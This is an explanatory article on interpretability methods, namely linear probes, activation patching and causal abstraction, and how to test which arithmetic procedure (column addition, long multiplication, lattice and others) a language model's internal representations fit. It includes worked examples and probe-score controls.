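# Probing language models for the arithmetic procedure their internal representations fit

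## What is being asked when a model's internals are tested against an arithmetic procedure?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It learns to do arithmetic during training, without anyone programming in a procedure, and the steps between a question and its answer lie in long lists of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, try to identify those steps. One way is to compare the numbers with the intermediate results of a known procedure, such as the column addition taught in schools.

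Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers 36 + 59 correctly without writing out any working. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that one pathway in the model estimates the answer at around 92, while another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. The model could also have reached 95 by recalling a huge memorised addition table, or by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions both possibilities. Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it.

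A correct sum doesn't show which procedure a model used, because different procedures give the same answer. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the general point with Maha, a driver who has to collect her children from school by an unfamiliar route. If she gets home with them, she may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a rule that happened to work, such as always turning right. If she fails, she may still have had a map but met a closed road. A wrong sum is also inconclusive, since a model could follow column addition throughout and make a single mistake.

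### The parts of a language model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or groups of digits. Models differ in how they split numbers, but long numbers usually become several tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) avoids this in its experiments on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, by using operands no larger than 250 for addition and 23 for multiplication. Tokens determine what the model must produce at each step. A model that writes one digit at a time from left to right must output the 9 of 95 before the 5, so it has to account for any carry from the ones column before it writes the ones digit.

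Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands of entries, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at the equals sign can come to hold something about both 36 and 59. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the process as a running sum. Leaving out some technical detail, for layer ℓ it is

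h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The vector h_ℓ is the hidden state at one position after layer ℓ, and the sequence of these vectors across layers is the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream, so what an early layer adds can still be present many layers later, even if no later part of the model uses it.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "36 + 59 =", a model that adds well gives most of the probability to 95, or to 9 if it writes one digit at a time. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

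To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts one chosen quantity from the hidden state while the language model stays fixed. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. Researchers also choose where in the model to probe. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gave a model 800 sums of two three-digit numbers and examined the hidden state at the equals sign, the last point before the answer begins. The digits became easier to separate in the deeper layers.

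Activation patching changes the model's computation, whereas a probe leaves it alone. Suppose a researcher runs a model on 36 + 59, where the ones column sends a carry of 1 to the tens column, and stores the hidden states. The researcher then runs the model on 36 + 52, which has no carry and comes to 88. Partway through this second run, the researcher replaces the part of the hidden state that seems to hold the carry with the same part from the first run. If that part does hold the carry, and later layers use it, the tens column now comes to 3 + 5 + 1 and the model should answer 98. That answer is informative because it is correct for neither sum. An answer of 95 would suggest that the patch had copied over the whole result of the first sum, and an unrelated answer such as 71 would suggest that it had merely disrupted the computation.

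Many patching experiments are coarser tests. In the addition study *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), the experimenters ran a model on two problems with different answers and replaced one component's entire output in the second run with its output from the first. They did this for 1,000 pairs of inputs per task. When such a patch restores the first problem's answer, it gives causal evidence that the component carries information the model needs, as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains. It does not identify that information, which could be a carry, an operand or the finished sum. The choice of the second input can also change the results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, experiments on addition and subtraction in GPT-J gave different results depending on whether the experimenters disturbed the prompt with random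 noise or swapped in other numbers.

### Four claims that need different evidence

A researcher might claim that a model gets the answer right, that an intermediate quantity can be decoded from its hidden states, that the model causally uses that quantity, or that the model as a whole carries out a procedure. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs its own evidence.

We can check whether a model does arithmetic correctly by looking only at its answers, provided the test covers a broad range of problems. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, point out that a model can compute 47 × 36 and then fail on 89 × 67. (The strongest model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no errors in their original range of problems, but it wrote at least ten times as much text as the others.) A broad test can also rule out some methods. In Yetman's example, a multiplication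 table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. A model that reliably answers problems absent from its training data is therefore doing more than looking up answers, but the test doesn't show what else it is doing.

A quantity is decodable if a probe can predict it better than a suitable baseline on problems the probe was not trained on. This shows that the hidden state contains the information in a form the probe can extract. Even this result needs careful interpretation in arithmetic, because the prompt contains everything needed to work out every intermediate quantity. A powerful enough probe could find the 6 and the 9 in the hidden state and add them itself. Researchers therefore favour simple probes. Yetman compares the situation to a scavenger hunt: if a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but a child getting stuck does not show that the clues lead nowhere. Similarly,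 a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent.

To show that a model causally uses a quantity, a researcher has to change it and see the answer change as the procedure predicts. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) paired addition problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that swapping the carry should change only the answer digit in that column. A patch that merely changed the output did not count as a success. By this standard, the carries in Dalton's models could be decoded but not reliably controlled.

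Lindsey and colleagues report a successful intervention on a different quantity. The model had to predict the publication year in a journal citation by adding the volume number to the journal's founding year. They identified a pattern of activity in the model that represented "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". When they replaced it with the pattern for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 ending in 8.

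Negative results are harder to interpret. Yetman observes that if a house burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike, preventing only one of them would not have saved it. A model may likewise hold the same information in several places, so that changing one copy does not change the answer.

The claim that a model carries out a whole procedure is much stronger. It requires that the model use every intermediate quantity, that each quantity depend on the earlier ones as the procedure specifies, and that this hold across the range of problems. One good result, such as the swap in the citation experiment, is not enough to establish this. Column addition also includes the step "6 plus 9 ends in 5", so the swap fits column addition as well as it fits combining a rough estimate with a last digit. Only the way the model arrives at the tens digit could distinguish the two.

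A formal version of this test is called causal abstraction. Researchers pair each variable in a written-out algorithm with part of the network's internal state, swap those parts between inputs, and check that the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats passing the test as necessary for a valid interpretation but holds that the test needs supplementing, partly because it is all or nothing and gives no partial score to an account that explains only some of a model's behaviour. More awkwardly for the test, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several different algorithms that all scored perfectly on the same network. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Sutter and others in which a sufficiently complex pairing could match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen algorithm.

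One reply is to accept the consequence. The philosophical paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) leans towards counting any such match as implementation, on the ground that it makes manipulation and control possible in principle. The paper adds that a hypothesis about the algorithm should predict appropriate behaviour on new versions of the task. This added requirement matters most in arithmetic, where a match found on two-digit sums is much stronger evidence if it also predicts what the model does with four digits. Dalton does not assume that the model has a single conventional algorithm.

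### Two senses of "compatible"

The evidence often doesn't establish a whole procedure, so researchers need a weaker word, "compatible". A procedure is compatible with a model when the model looks as one would expect if it followed that procedure. Balter and colleagues use the word in two senses that are easy to confuse.

In one sense, compatibility concerns hidden states: they contain the procedure's intermediate quantities, such as the carries of column addition. In the other, it concerns output probabilities. The researcher gives the model a problem followed by a short description of a method, for instance one that begins by telling the reader to start with the ones digits, and measures how probable the model finds that text. The measure is the forced-completion loss,

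loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | the problem and the tokens before t),

where T is the number of tokens in the description and the sum runs over all of them. A lower loss means that the description is a more natural continuation for that model. Balter and colleagues state plainly that this is not a direct readout of the model's internal algorithm.

The two senses can apply to different procedures within a single model. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Column addition was evidently natural for the model to write, but the pathways they had traced inside it looked quite different.

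### Why arithmetic, and why the method matters

Outside arithmetic, researchers often cannot say exactly what a probe should find. Yetman recounts an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy collapsed on negated versions of them. The probes had apparently learned something that only correlated with truth in the original examples.

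A carry is a much better target. Its definition is undisputed, its value follows from the operands, and a researcher can generate as many problems as needed with or without one. Different procedures also produce different intermediate values. For 47 × 36, splitting 36 into 30 and 6 gives 1,410 and 282, while splitting 47 into 40 and 7 gives 1,440 and 252, and both pairs add up to 1,692. Even with an exact definition, though, a probe can confuse a carry with something correlated with it. Of the ten ordered pairs of digits whose sum ends in 0, nine produce a carry, so a probe that had found only the last digit of the answer could look like a fairly good carry detector on those sums.

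The procedure a model uses to add affects which mistakes to expect. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats an answer digit that is one too low as a sign that the model lost a carry internally, and a digit that is one too high as a sign that it invented one. This reading assumes that the model otherwise adds each column correctly. An answer of 85 to 36 + 59 fits this reading, but a model would also give 85 if it got the last digit right and its rough estimate was too low. The sum 32 + 52 can help distinguish the two explanations because it has no carry to lose. A model whose only fault was losing carries would never answer 74, but a model that estimated poorly easily could.

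The question also affects how far to trust a model's description of its own working. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such examples. The explanation it gave for 36 + 59 is correct arithmetic, but someone who used it to predict the model's errors would look for lost carries, and the model's computation may not use carries.

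## What would each procedure leave inside a model?

To find a procedure inside a model, a researcher first needs to know which intermediate numbers the procedure produces. For example, people can work out 47 × 36 = 1,692 by hand in at least half a dozen ways, and these methods share more intermediate numbers than one might expect.

### Ways to work out 47 × 36

To multiply 47 by 36 using long multiplication, the usual school method, a pupil multiplies 47 by one digit of 36 at a time. For the 6, the pupil calculates 7 × 6 = 42, writes 2 and carries 4, then calculates 4 × 6 + 4 = 28, which makes the first row 282. For the 3, the pupil calculates 7 × 3 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2, then calculates 4 × 3 + 2 = 14. This gives 141, which becomes 1,410 because the 3 stands for 30. The two rows add up to 1,692. Each row is a partial product, the product of one operand and part of the other.

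*Modern Computer Arithmetic* (2010), a book on how computers handle large numbers, gives almost the same procedure but adds each row to a running total as soon as the row is complete. This makes no difference with two rows, but with four, the running totals include numbers that a pupil who adds all the rows at the end never writes down.

Splitting 47 instead of 36 gives 40 × 36 = 1,440 and 7 × 36 = 252. Balter and colleagues call this distributive decomposition and treat it as a different method from long multiplication, but the partial products don't distinguish the two. Long multiplication has the rows 252 and 1,440 if the pupil writes the problem as 36 × 47, and decomposition gives 1,410 and 282 if someone splits 36 into 30 and 6. Decomposition may well feel different to someone doing it mentally, who can skip the digit-by-digit carrying.

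Rounding and compensating means replacing an awkward operand with a round one and correcting afterwards. For 47 × 36, one can calculate 50 × 36 = 1,800 and then subtract the extra 3 × 36 = 108 to get 1,692. Rounding 36 up to 40 instead gives 1,880 − 188. The general version that Balter and colleagues used to generate training examples rounds both operands, giving 2,000 − 200 − 120 + 12. These versions produce different intermediate values, so a researcher has to decide which one to look for.

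*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the lattice method as multiplying every part of one operand by every part of the other before adding anything. For 47 × 36, the four products are 40 × 30 = 1,200, 40 × 6 = 240, 7 × 30 = 210 and 7 × 6 = 42.

Egyptian doubling needs no multiplication table. Doubling 47 repeatedly gives 94, 188, 376, 752 and 1,504, which are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times 47. Since 36 = 32 + 4, the answer is 1,504 + 188. Doubling 36 instead would mean adding five numbers, because 47 = 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1. Repeated addition, which adds up 36 copies of 47, includes 188, 282, 1,410 and 1,504 among its running totals.

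To test for these methods, Deng and colleagues listed partial products for each. For standard multiplication, they multiplied each whole operand by each digit of the other, so the list for 47 × 36 contains 282, 141, 252 and 144. These numbers cover the rows of both 47 × 36 and 36 × 47. Finding all four in a model would therefore not show which operand it splits, or whether it splits either.

### Adding by columns

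One more method matters a great deal for the experiments on language models. It uses the same four digit products as the lattice but adds them one column of the answer at a time. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, so that 47 has a_0 = 7 and a_1 = 4, and 36 has b_0 = 6 and b_1 = 3. The column sum collects every digit product that belongs in column k:

s_k = Σ a_i b_j, over all i and j with i + j = k.

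The column total adds the carry from the column to the right:

t_k = s_k + r_(k−1), with r_(−1) = 0.

The answer digit is the last digit of the total, and the rest moves on as the carry:

answer digit = t_k mod 10, and r_k = ⌊t_k / 10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 47 × 36 this gives:

| Column k | Digit products | s_k | Carry in | t_k | Answer digit | Carry out, r_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
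| 0 (ones) | 7 × 6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 (tens) | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 | 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 4 × 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 (thousands) | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) present these equations as one way to compute each digit, with ĉ_k in place of t_k. They note that t_k is enough to determine both the answer digit and the next carry, and that it depends on every digit product a_i b_j with i + j ≤ k. When both operands have four digits, the ones digit of the answer depends on one digit product, the thousands digit on ten, and the highest digits on all sixteen.

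Engineers treat working by rows and working by columns as separate methods. *Fast Multi-precision Multiplication for Public-Key Cryptography on Embedded Microprocessors* (Hutter and Wenger, 2018) describes both for numbers too long for a small chip to handle in one piece. Both methods use the same digit products but add them in a different order, and that order determines which intermediate sums appear. In long multiplication of 47 × 36, the tens column of the final addition is 8 + 1 = 9, and the number 49 never appears.

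### "Carry" does not name one quantity

The carries differ too. In long multiplication, the pupil carries 4 while working out 282 and 2 while working out 1,410, and the final addition needs no carry. Column accumulation has carries of 4, 4 and 1, though the last only moves a 1 into an empty thousands column. If that counts as a carry, so do the 2 at the front of 282 and the 1 at the front of 1,410, and long multiplication then carries 4 and 2 in one row and 2 and 1 in the other.

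The two procedures' carries differ more when the digits are larger. In 79 × 78, a worked example from Balter and colleagues, the rows are 632 and 5,530. The pupil carries 7 and 6 within the rows and then 1 in the final addition. By columns, the totals are 72, 126 and 61, and the carries are 7, 12 and 6. A carry of 12 is impossible within a row, where the largest is 8. *Quantum Advantage with Adaptive Shallow Circuits* (2026) makes the same point about binary multiplication by columns, where the carry is a whole number rather than a single bit because one column can hold many products. In decimal, a column carry can reach 17 when both operands have two digits and 35 when both have four. A probe for row carries and a probe for column carries therefore have different ranges of possible answers.

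The lattice method on paper gives another pattern. A pupil draws a grid, writes each digit product in a cell with its tens digit and ones digit on either side of a diagonal line, and adds along the diagonals. For 47 × 36, the diagonals from the ones place up are 2, then 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, then 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, then 1. This example has no carries between diagonals, because the tens digit of each product is already in the next diagonal and no diagonal adds up to 10 or more.

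The fast multiplication program in *Leveraging SIMD for Accelerating Large-number Arithmetic* (Das, Bichhawat and Patel, 2026) does much the same. It computes all the products of its 52-bit "digits" at once, splits each product into a low half and a high half, and adds the high half to the next column before any carrying starts. In decimal, its columns for 47 × 36 would hold 2, 9, 6 and 1, where Bai and colleagues' equations give 42, 49, 16 and 1. So a program can work strictly by columns without ever forming t_k.

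A probe for t_k therefore tests for column accumulation in the particular form given above. It doesn't test for schoolbook multiplication in general. If it fails, the model might still multiply row by row. If it succeeds, that is no evidence for rows. Bai and colleagues had a different question in mind, namely whether their model brings together all the digit products that a given answer digit requires, and t_k suits that purpose well. (The worked examples their model saw during training were in fact laid out in rows, with running sums.)

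The carry out of the ones column is an exception. Here it is 4 in both long multiplication and column accumulation. The two procedures produce the same carry for every pair of operands because only one digit product has entered the calculation by then, so a probe for that carry cannot distinguish them.

### Carries in addition

Addition uses the same equations with a simpler column sum, s_k = a_k + b_k. For 478 + 356 = 834, the column sums are 14, 12 and 7, the column totals are 14, 13 and 8, and the carries are 1, 1 and 0. With two operands, a carry is never more than 1.

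There are other ways to add 478 and 356 besides column addition. Someone adding from the left gets 400 + 300 = 700, adds 70 + 50 to reach 820, and adds 8 + 6 to reach 834. Someone who rounds gets 500 + 356 = 856 and subtracts 22. Someone could also combine a rough estimate with the last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Only column addition produces the totals 14, 13 and 8. The carries are less distinctive, because anyone can work them out from the operands and the answer, whatever method produced the answer. For example, the tens digit of 834 is 3, but 7 + 5 ends in 2, so a 1 must have been carried from the ones.

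Addition has an ambiguity too. In 478 + 356, the tens column adds up to 12 and would send a carry to the hundreds even if nothing came in from the ones. In 478 + 326 = 804, the tens column adds up to 9 and sends a carry only because a 1 arrives from the ones. A column that adds up to 8 or less never carries, one that adds up to 10 or more always does, and one that adds up to 9 carries only if it receives a carry.

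Das and colleagues built their addition program around this distinction. It adds all the columns in parallel, then adds all the carries to the next columns in parallel. For 478 + 326, the first step gives the digits 7, 9 and 4, with a carry from the ones column. Adding that carry turns the 9 into a 10, which creates a new carry and requires an extra step. A second round of carrying is so unlikely with 64-bit words in place of decimal digits that it never happened in their tests on random numbers. But one pair of decimal digits in ten adds up to 9, so these cases will come up often for a language model that adds by columns.

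"The carry out of the tens" can therefore mean the carry that the tens digits generate by themselves or the carry that finally leaves the column. With random digits, the two differ only when the tens digits add up to 9 and the ones digits to at least 10, which happens in 4.5% of sums. A probe tested on random sums would therefore get almost the same score whichever carry it had found. Distinguishing the two requires sums like 478 + 326.

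### Writing the highest digit first

Language models usually write numbers from the left, so in 36 + 59 they have to account for the carry before writing the first digit. With longer numbers, that digit can depend on a chain of carries. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but raising the last digit of 444 by 1 causes a carry in every column and makes the answer 1,000. Without written working, the model has to work out these carries in the layers it runs before its first answer token.

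Bai and colleagues avoided the problem by having their model write the lowest digit first. It can then deal with one carry at a time and read back the digits it has already written. The order also affects where to probe. In a model that writes from the right, the natural place to look for t_k is the position where the model is about to write digit k. In a model that writes from the left, any carries that affect the first digit must do so before the model writes it, so the equals sign is the obvious place to look.

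That doesn't mean a model has to compute each carry separately. An estimate of 480 + 360 = 840 is enough to show that 478 + 356 starts with an 8. The model needs something more exact only when the sum is close to a boundary, as in 445 + 555 = 1000.

### Which intermediates separate which procedures

The next table sorts the intermediates of 47 × 36 by the procedures that produce them. It leaves out repeated addition, which passes through every multiple of 47 up to the answer. It includes Karatsuba's method, which software libraries use for very large numbers, as Das and colleagues mention. That method finds the column sum 45 with fewer multiplications. It computes 4 × 3 = 12, 7 × 6 = 42 and (4 + 7) × (3 + 6) = 99, then subtracts the first two products from the third to get 99 − 12 − 42 = 45.

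| Quantity | Procedures that produce it | What it fails to separate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 6 = 42 | Long multiplication, lattice, column accumulation, Karatsuba | Any of these from the others |
| Carry of 4 out of the ones | Long multiplication, column accumulation | Rows from columns |
| 7 × 3 = 21 and 4 × 6 = 24 | Long multiplication, lattice, column accumulation | Any of these from the others |
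| 4 × 6 + 4 = 28 | Long multiplication of 47 by 36 | Nothing listed here |
| 282 and 1,410 | Long multiplication of 47 by 36, splitting 36 | Long multiplication from splitting |
| 252 and 1,440 | Long multiplication of 36 by 47, splitting 47 | Long multiplication from splitting |
| Column sum 45 | Column accumulation, Karatsuba | Column accumulation from Karatsuba |
| Column total 49 | Column accumulation | Nothing listed here |
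| 1,800 and 108 | Rounding 47 to 50 | Nothing listed here |
| 188 | Egyptian doubling, rounding 36 to 40 | Doubling from rounding |
| 376, 752 and 1,504 | Egyptian doubling | Nothing listed here |
| Digits of 1,692 | All of them | Everything |

A quantity can help decide between two procedures only if they differ on it, which rules out several natural targets. Finding 7 × 6 = 42 in a hidden state would be a discovery about the model, but it wouldn't eliminate any of the digit-by-digit methods. The intermediate 28 is far more useful, because only a procedure that adds the carry within a row would produce it.

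The table describes a single problem, but researchers train a probe on many. A coincidence in one problem, such as the two equal carries of 4 in column accumulation, therefore does not affect the result. Procedures that differ in general but agree on the problems in a test are a more serious concern. For 12 × 13 = 156, the column sums are 6, 5 and 1 and nothing carries, so each column total equals its column sum and "no carry" is correct under any definition. Even a perfect probe could not distinguish a row-based procedure from a column-based one on a test made up of such problems.

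### Why a model may follow none of these

Each of these procedures uses one method to produce the whole answer. Training doesn't require a language model to do the same, since any computation that leads to the right digit works equally well.

Some digits of a product also take more work to find than others. A number in the forties times a number in the thirties lies between 1,200 and 1,911, so the first digit of 47 × 36 must be 1, which we can tell without carrying. The last digit follows from 7 × 6 alone. Deng and colleagues make a similar point about 48 × 39 = 1,872. The units digits, 8 and 9, determine the final 2, but the 7 next to it depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the carry from 8 × 9. A model could estimate the first digit, look up the last, and do something like column accumulation only for the digits in between. A researcher might then find column totals only for those middle digits.

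A model's choice of procedure could also vary from problem to problem. Balter and colleagues cite research finding that people choose an arithmetic method according to the operands, their experience and the context. Someone who knows that 49 × 51 is 50² − 1 is unlikely to use long multiplication for it, but the same trick is not much use for 79 × 68. If a model also switches methods, a probe score averaged over all problems would mix the results of several procedures.

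A model might also use a procedure that no person uses. Long multiplication suits someone with a pencil who can keep only a few numbers in mind. Chips have different constraints, and engineers choose methods to suit them. Hutter and Wenger count 208 memory operations for multiplying two numbers of eight machine words each by rows, and 144 by columns. Das and colleagues reorganised both addition and multiplication for processors that apply one instruction to many values at once. A language model can do many computations in parallel within a layer, but a step that depends on the result of another generally has to wait for a later part of the network, and the number of layers is fixed. A long chain of carries is therefore hard to fit into the network, and a method that shortens or avoids the chain would have an advantage even if it seemed absurd to someone working on paper.

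Such a method need not involve digits and carries. It might work with a geometric representation of whole numbers, or combine many rules of thumb that each narrow down the answer. A researcher could then test for every quantity in the table and find none of them, even though the model multiplies in a regular way.

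## How is a probe for a carry or a partial product built, and which scores mean something?

Most of the work of building a probe for a carry comes before training. To find the carry into the hundreds column in sums such as 478 + 326, a researcher must decide exactly what the probe should predict, where in the language model to look, which sums to use, and which of them to hold out for testing. Getting any of these choices wrong can produce a high score for a model that never computes a carry, or a low score for one that does.

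### The recipe

A probe's target has to be a formula that gives one value for each problem. "The carry into the hundreds" is too vague, because for 478 + 326 it is 0 or 1 depending on whether the carry from the ones counts. Similarly, a partial product in 47 × 36 could mean the row 282, its last digit, or the single-digit product 42. The researcher also has to choose between the correct value and the value implied by the model's answer. These differ only when the model makes a mistake, so problems that the model always gets right can't separate them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used 800 sums, about half of which the model got wrong, and trained one set of probes for the correct digit and another for the digit the model was about to write.

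The next choice is which token position to probe. Even a model that writes from the left may not represent the carry at the equals sign, since it might work out the carry earlier or only when it writes the tens digit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes giving the probe either the hidden state at one chosen token or a combination of the states at several tokens, such as their average. Averaging is risky in arithmetic because it can blur the difference between a 4 in the hundreds place and a 4 in the ones place.

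Researchers often choose a layer by training a separate probe at every layer, and sometimes at every token position too. With an eight-token prompt and a 26-layer model, probing every layer and position takes 208 probes. The best of 208 scores will be partly due to luck, so the researcher should pick the layer and position on one set of problems and report the score on another.

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of layer and token position affects a probe's accuracy, though not in arithmetic. Two language models guided a character through a grid with walls, and probes predicted the direction of the next move from the models' hidden states. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Token position mattered more. An automatic method found positions where the model seemed disposed to produce words about direction.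 Probes did better there than at random positions in every layer, by 12 to 16 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 25 in the other model.

The researcher then runs the language model on each problem and saves the chosen hidden state with its label. The labels should be balanced. This is easy for addition problems, because the ones column produces a carry 45% of the time when the digits are random. In multiplication, the carry out of the ones column is 0 for 42 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and 8 for only one pair, 9 × 9. A probe that always answered 0 would be right 42% of the time, although the carry has nine possible values. The researcher can sample equal numbers of each carry, or calculate the accuracy for each value separately and average the results, which lowers that probe's score to 11%. Neither method helps much with a carry of 8, because both numbers in every such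 problem end in 9, and a probe that merely detected the nines would get all of these problems right.

Splitting the problems at random into a training set and a test set isn't enough either. The problem 47 × 36 may be new to the probe, but 7 and 6 have almost certainly appeared together in the ones place during training: 560 random problems, the size of the training set in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, contain more than 99% of the possible pairs. A flexible probe could memorise the carry for each pair without finding a carry in the model. To prevent this, the researcher removes every problem with 7 and 6 in the ones place, in either order, from the training set. For the partial product 47 × 6 = 282, the combination to hold out is 47 with 6. (Some values can't survive such a split. If 9 × 9 is in the test set, the training set has no example of a carry of 8.)

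The researcher then fits the probe, adjusting its weights until its predictions match the training labels as well as possible. A hidden state with 2,000 entries gives even a linear probe 2,000 weights, enough to reproduce any 560 labels, even random ones, so a good score on the training set is worthless as evidence. Penalizing large weights makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the sample. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report the trend across layers as well as the best layer, and to include results from several random seeds and several splits of the data.

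### Which probe suits which target

In the formulas below, x is the hidden state and w·x is a weighted sum of its entries. For a target whose size matters, such as a column total or a partial product, the natural choice is linear regression:

ŷ = w·x + b.

The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe's predictions account for. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

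A carry in addition has only two values, so a logistic probe is the usual choice. It gives the probability of a carry as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

and predicts a carry when w·x + b is above 0. For a digit there is a version with a separate set of weights for each value, which predicts the value with the largest weighted sum:

ŷ = the i from 0 to 9 for which w_i·x is largest.

This version treats the digits as ten unrelated labels, so the state for 4 need not lie between the states for 3 and 5. It also works for the larger carries of column multiplication, if there are enough examples of each carry value.

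A circular probe assumes that the model arranges the digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock, with 9 next to 0. It treats two weighted sums as the coordinates of a point and reads off the angle:

θ = atan2(w_1·x, w_2·x), ŷ = 10θ / 2π.

This suits last digits, which return to 0 after 9, and needs two sets of weights instead of ten. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* compares all three with an MLP probe, which passes the hidden state through a layer of 512 units and can combine the state's entries nonlinearly.

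*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the quantity. A high score for a circular probe supports a different hypothesis from a high score for a regression, even when both predict the same digit.

### Why a good score can be empty

A probe can score well on several intermediate quantities even when the model has not yet begun to calculate. This can happen if the hidden state holds only the digits of both operands and holds them linearly, meaning that each digit's value is a weighted sum of the state's entries.

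For carries in addition, its score can be perfect. The carry into column k is 1 exactly when

Σ 10^i (a_i + b_i) ≥ 10^k, with i running from 0 to k − 1.

For the hundreds column of 478 + 326, the left side is 78 + 26 = 104, which is at least 100. The left side is a weighted sum of digits, so it is also a weighted sum of the state's entries, and a logistic probe needs only a weighted sum and a threshold. (Real hidden states are noisy, and a probe for the carry into the thousands would have to tell 999 from 1,000. Random sums rarely come that close.)

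The answer digit is harder to read. Take only the digits 0 and 5. The last digit of a + b is 0 for 0 + 0 and 5 + 5, and it is 5 for 0 + 5 and 5 + 0. Let D be the probe's weighted sum for the label 0 minus its weighted sum for the label 5. If the state holds the two operands separately, D must have the form g(a) + h(b). To get all four cases right, the probe needs D to be positive for 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 and negative for the other two. But

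D(0,0) + D(5,5) = g(0) + h(0) + g(5) + h(5) = D(0,5) + D(5,0),

and a positive number can't equal a negative one. The argument holds for any g and h, so the way the state encodes each digit makes no difference. A circular probe can't escape it, because its coordinates are weighted sums as well. If a linear probe does recover the answer digit reliably, then an earlier part of the network has already combined the operands.

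A linear probe can get part of the way to a product. We can split any product of two digits like this:

ab = 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25 + (a − 4.5)(b − 4.5).

The first three terms can be computed with a weighted sum of the digits, and only the last requires multiplying them. The first three terms give 38.25 for 7 × 6, which is close to 42, but 60.75 for 9 × 9, which is far below 81. If a and b are independent and uniformly distributed over the digits 0 to 9, the variance of ab is 402.2, and the first three terms account for 334.1 of it. A probe can therefore reach an R² of 0.83 on a state that contains no products.

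The column sums of multiplication have the same weakness. Each digit appears in only one product within a given column, so the leftover terms are independent and their variances add. For a column of m products, the leftover standard deviation is 8.25√m, and R² stays at 0.83. The middle column of a problem with two four-digit operands has four products, so the typical error there is about 16.5, which makes the prediction useless for finding the answer digit despite the high R².

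The table gives the best R² that a linear probe can reach for several targets when the state holds the digits separately. Every digit is assumed to be random, except in the last row.

| Target | Best R² from the digits alone |
|---|---|
| Column sum in addition | 1.00 |
| Column total in addition | 0.995 |
| Carry in addition | 0.67 |
| Answer digit in addition | 0 |
| Product of two digits | 0.83 |
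| Column sum in multiplication | 0.83 |
| Full product of two numbers from 10 to 99 | 0.90 |

The R² for the carry is only 0.67, even though a logistic probe can get every carry right. For a single column, the best linear regression is 0.1(a + b) − 0.45. It predicts 0.45 when the digits add up to 9 and 0.55 when they add up to 10, so rounding always gives the correct carry. But it predicts −0.45 for 0 + 0 and 1.35 for 9 + 9, where the carries are 0 and 1. Errors like these lower R² to exactly two thirds, and the result is the same for the carry into any column.

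That makes R² a better score than accuracy for carries in addition. If a model has worked out the carry and stores it as a definite 0 or 1, a regression on its internal representations can get an R² close to 1, which a regression on the digits alone never does. The column total is a poor target because it is easy to predict from the digits alone, so even an R² of 0.99 would be slightly below what the digits give.

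### What each control rules out

Real test sets don't match these assumptions exactly. First digits are usually not 0, and in one analysis *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used only operands whose sum was below 1,000, so a large first operand could only be paired with a small second one. The simplest control is therefore to fit the same kind of probe to the operand digits, without the language model. Giving the probe ten inputs for each digit, one per possible value, lets it use any function of any single digit. This control tests whether the target follows from the digits by a rule as simple as the probe.

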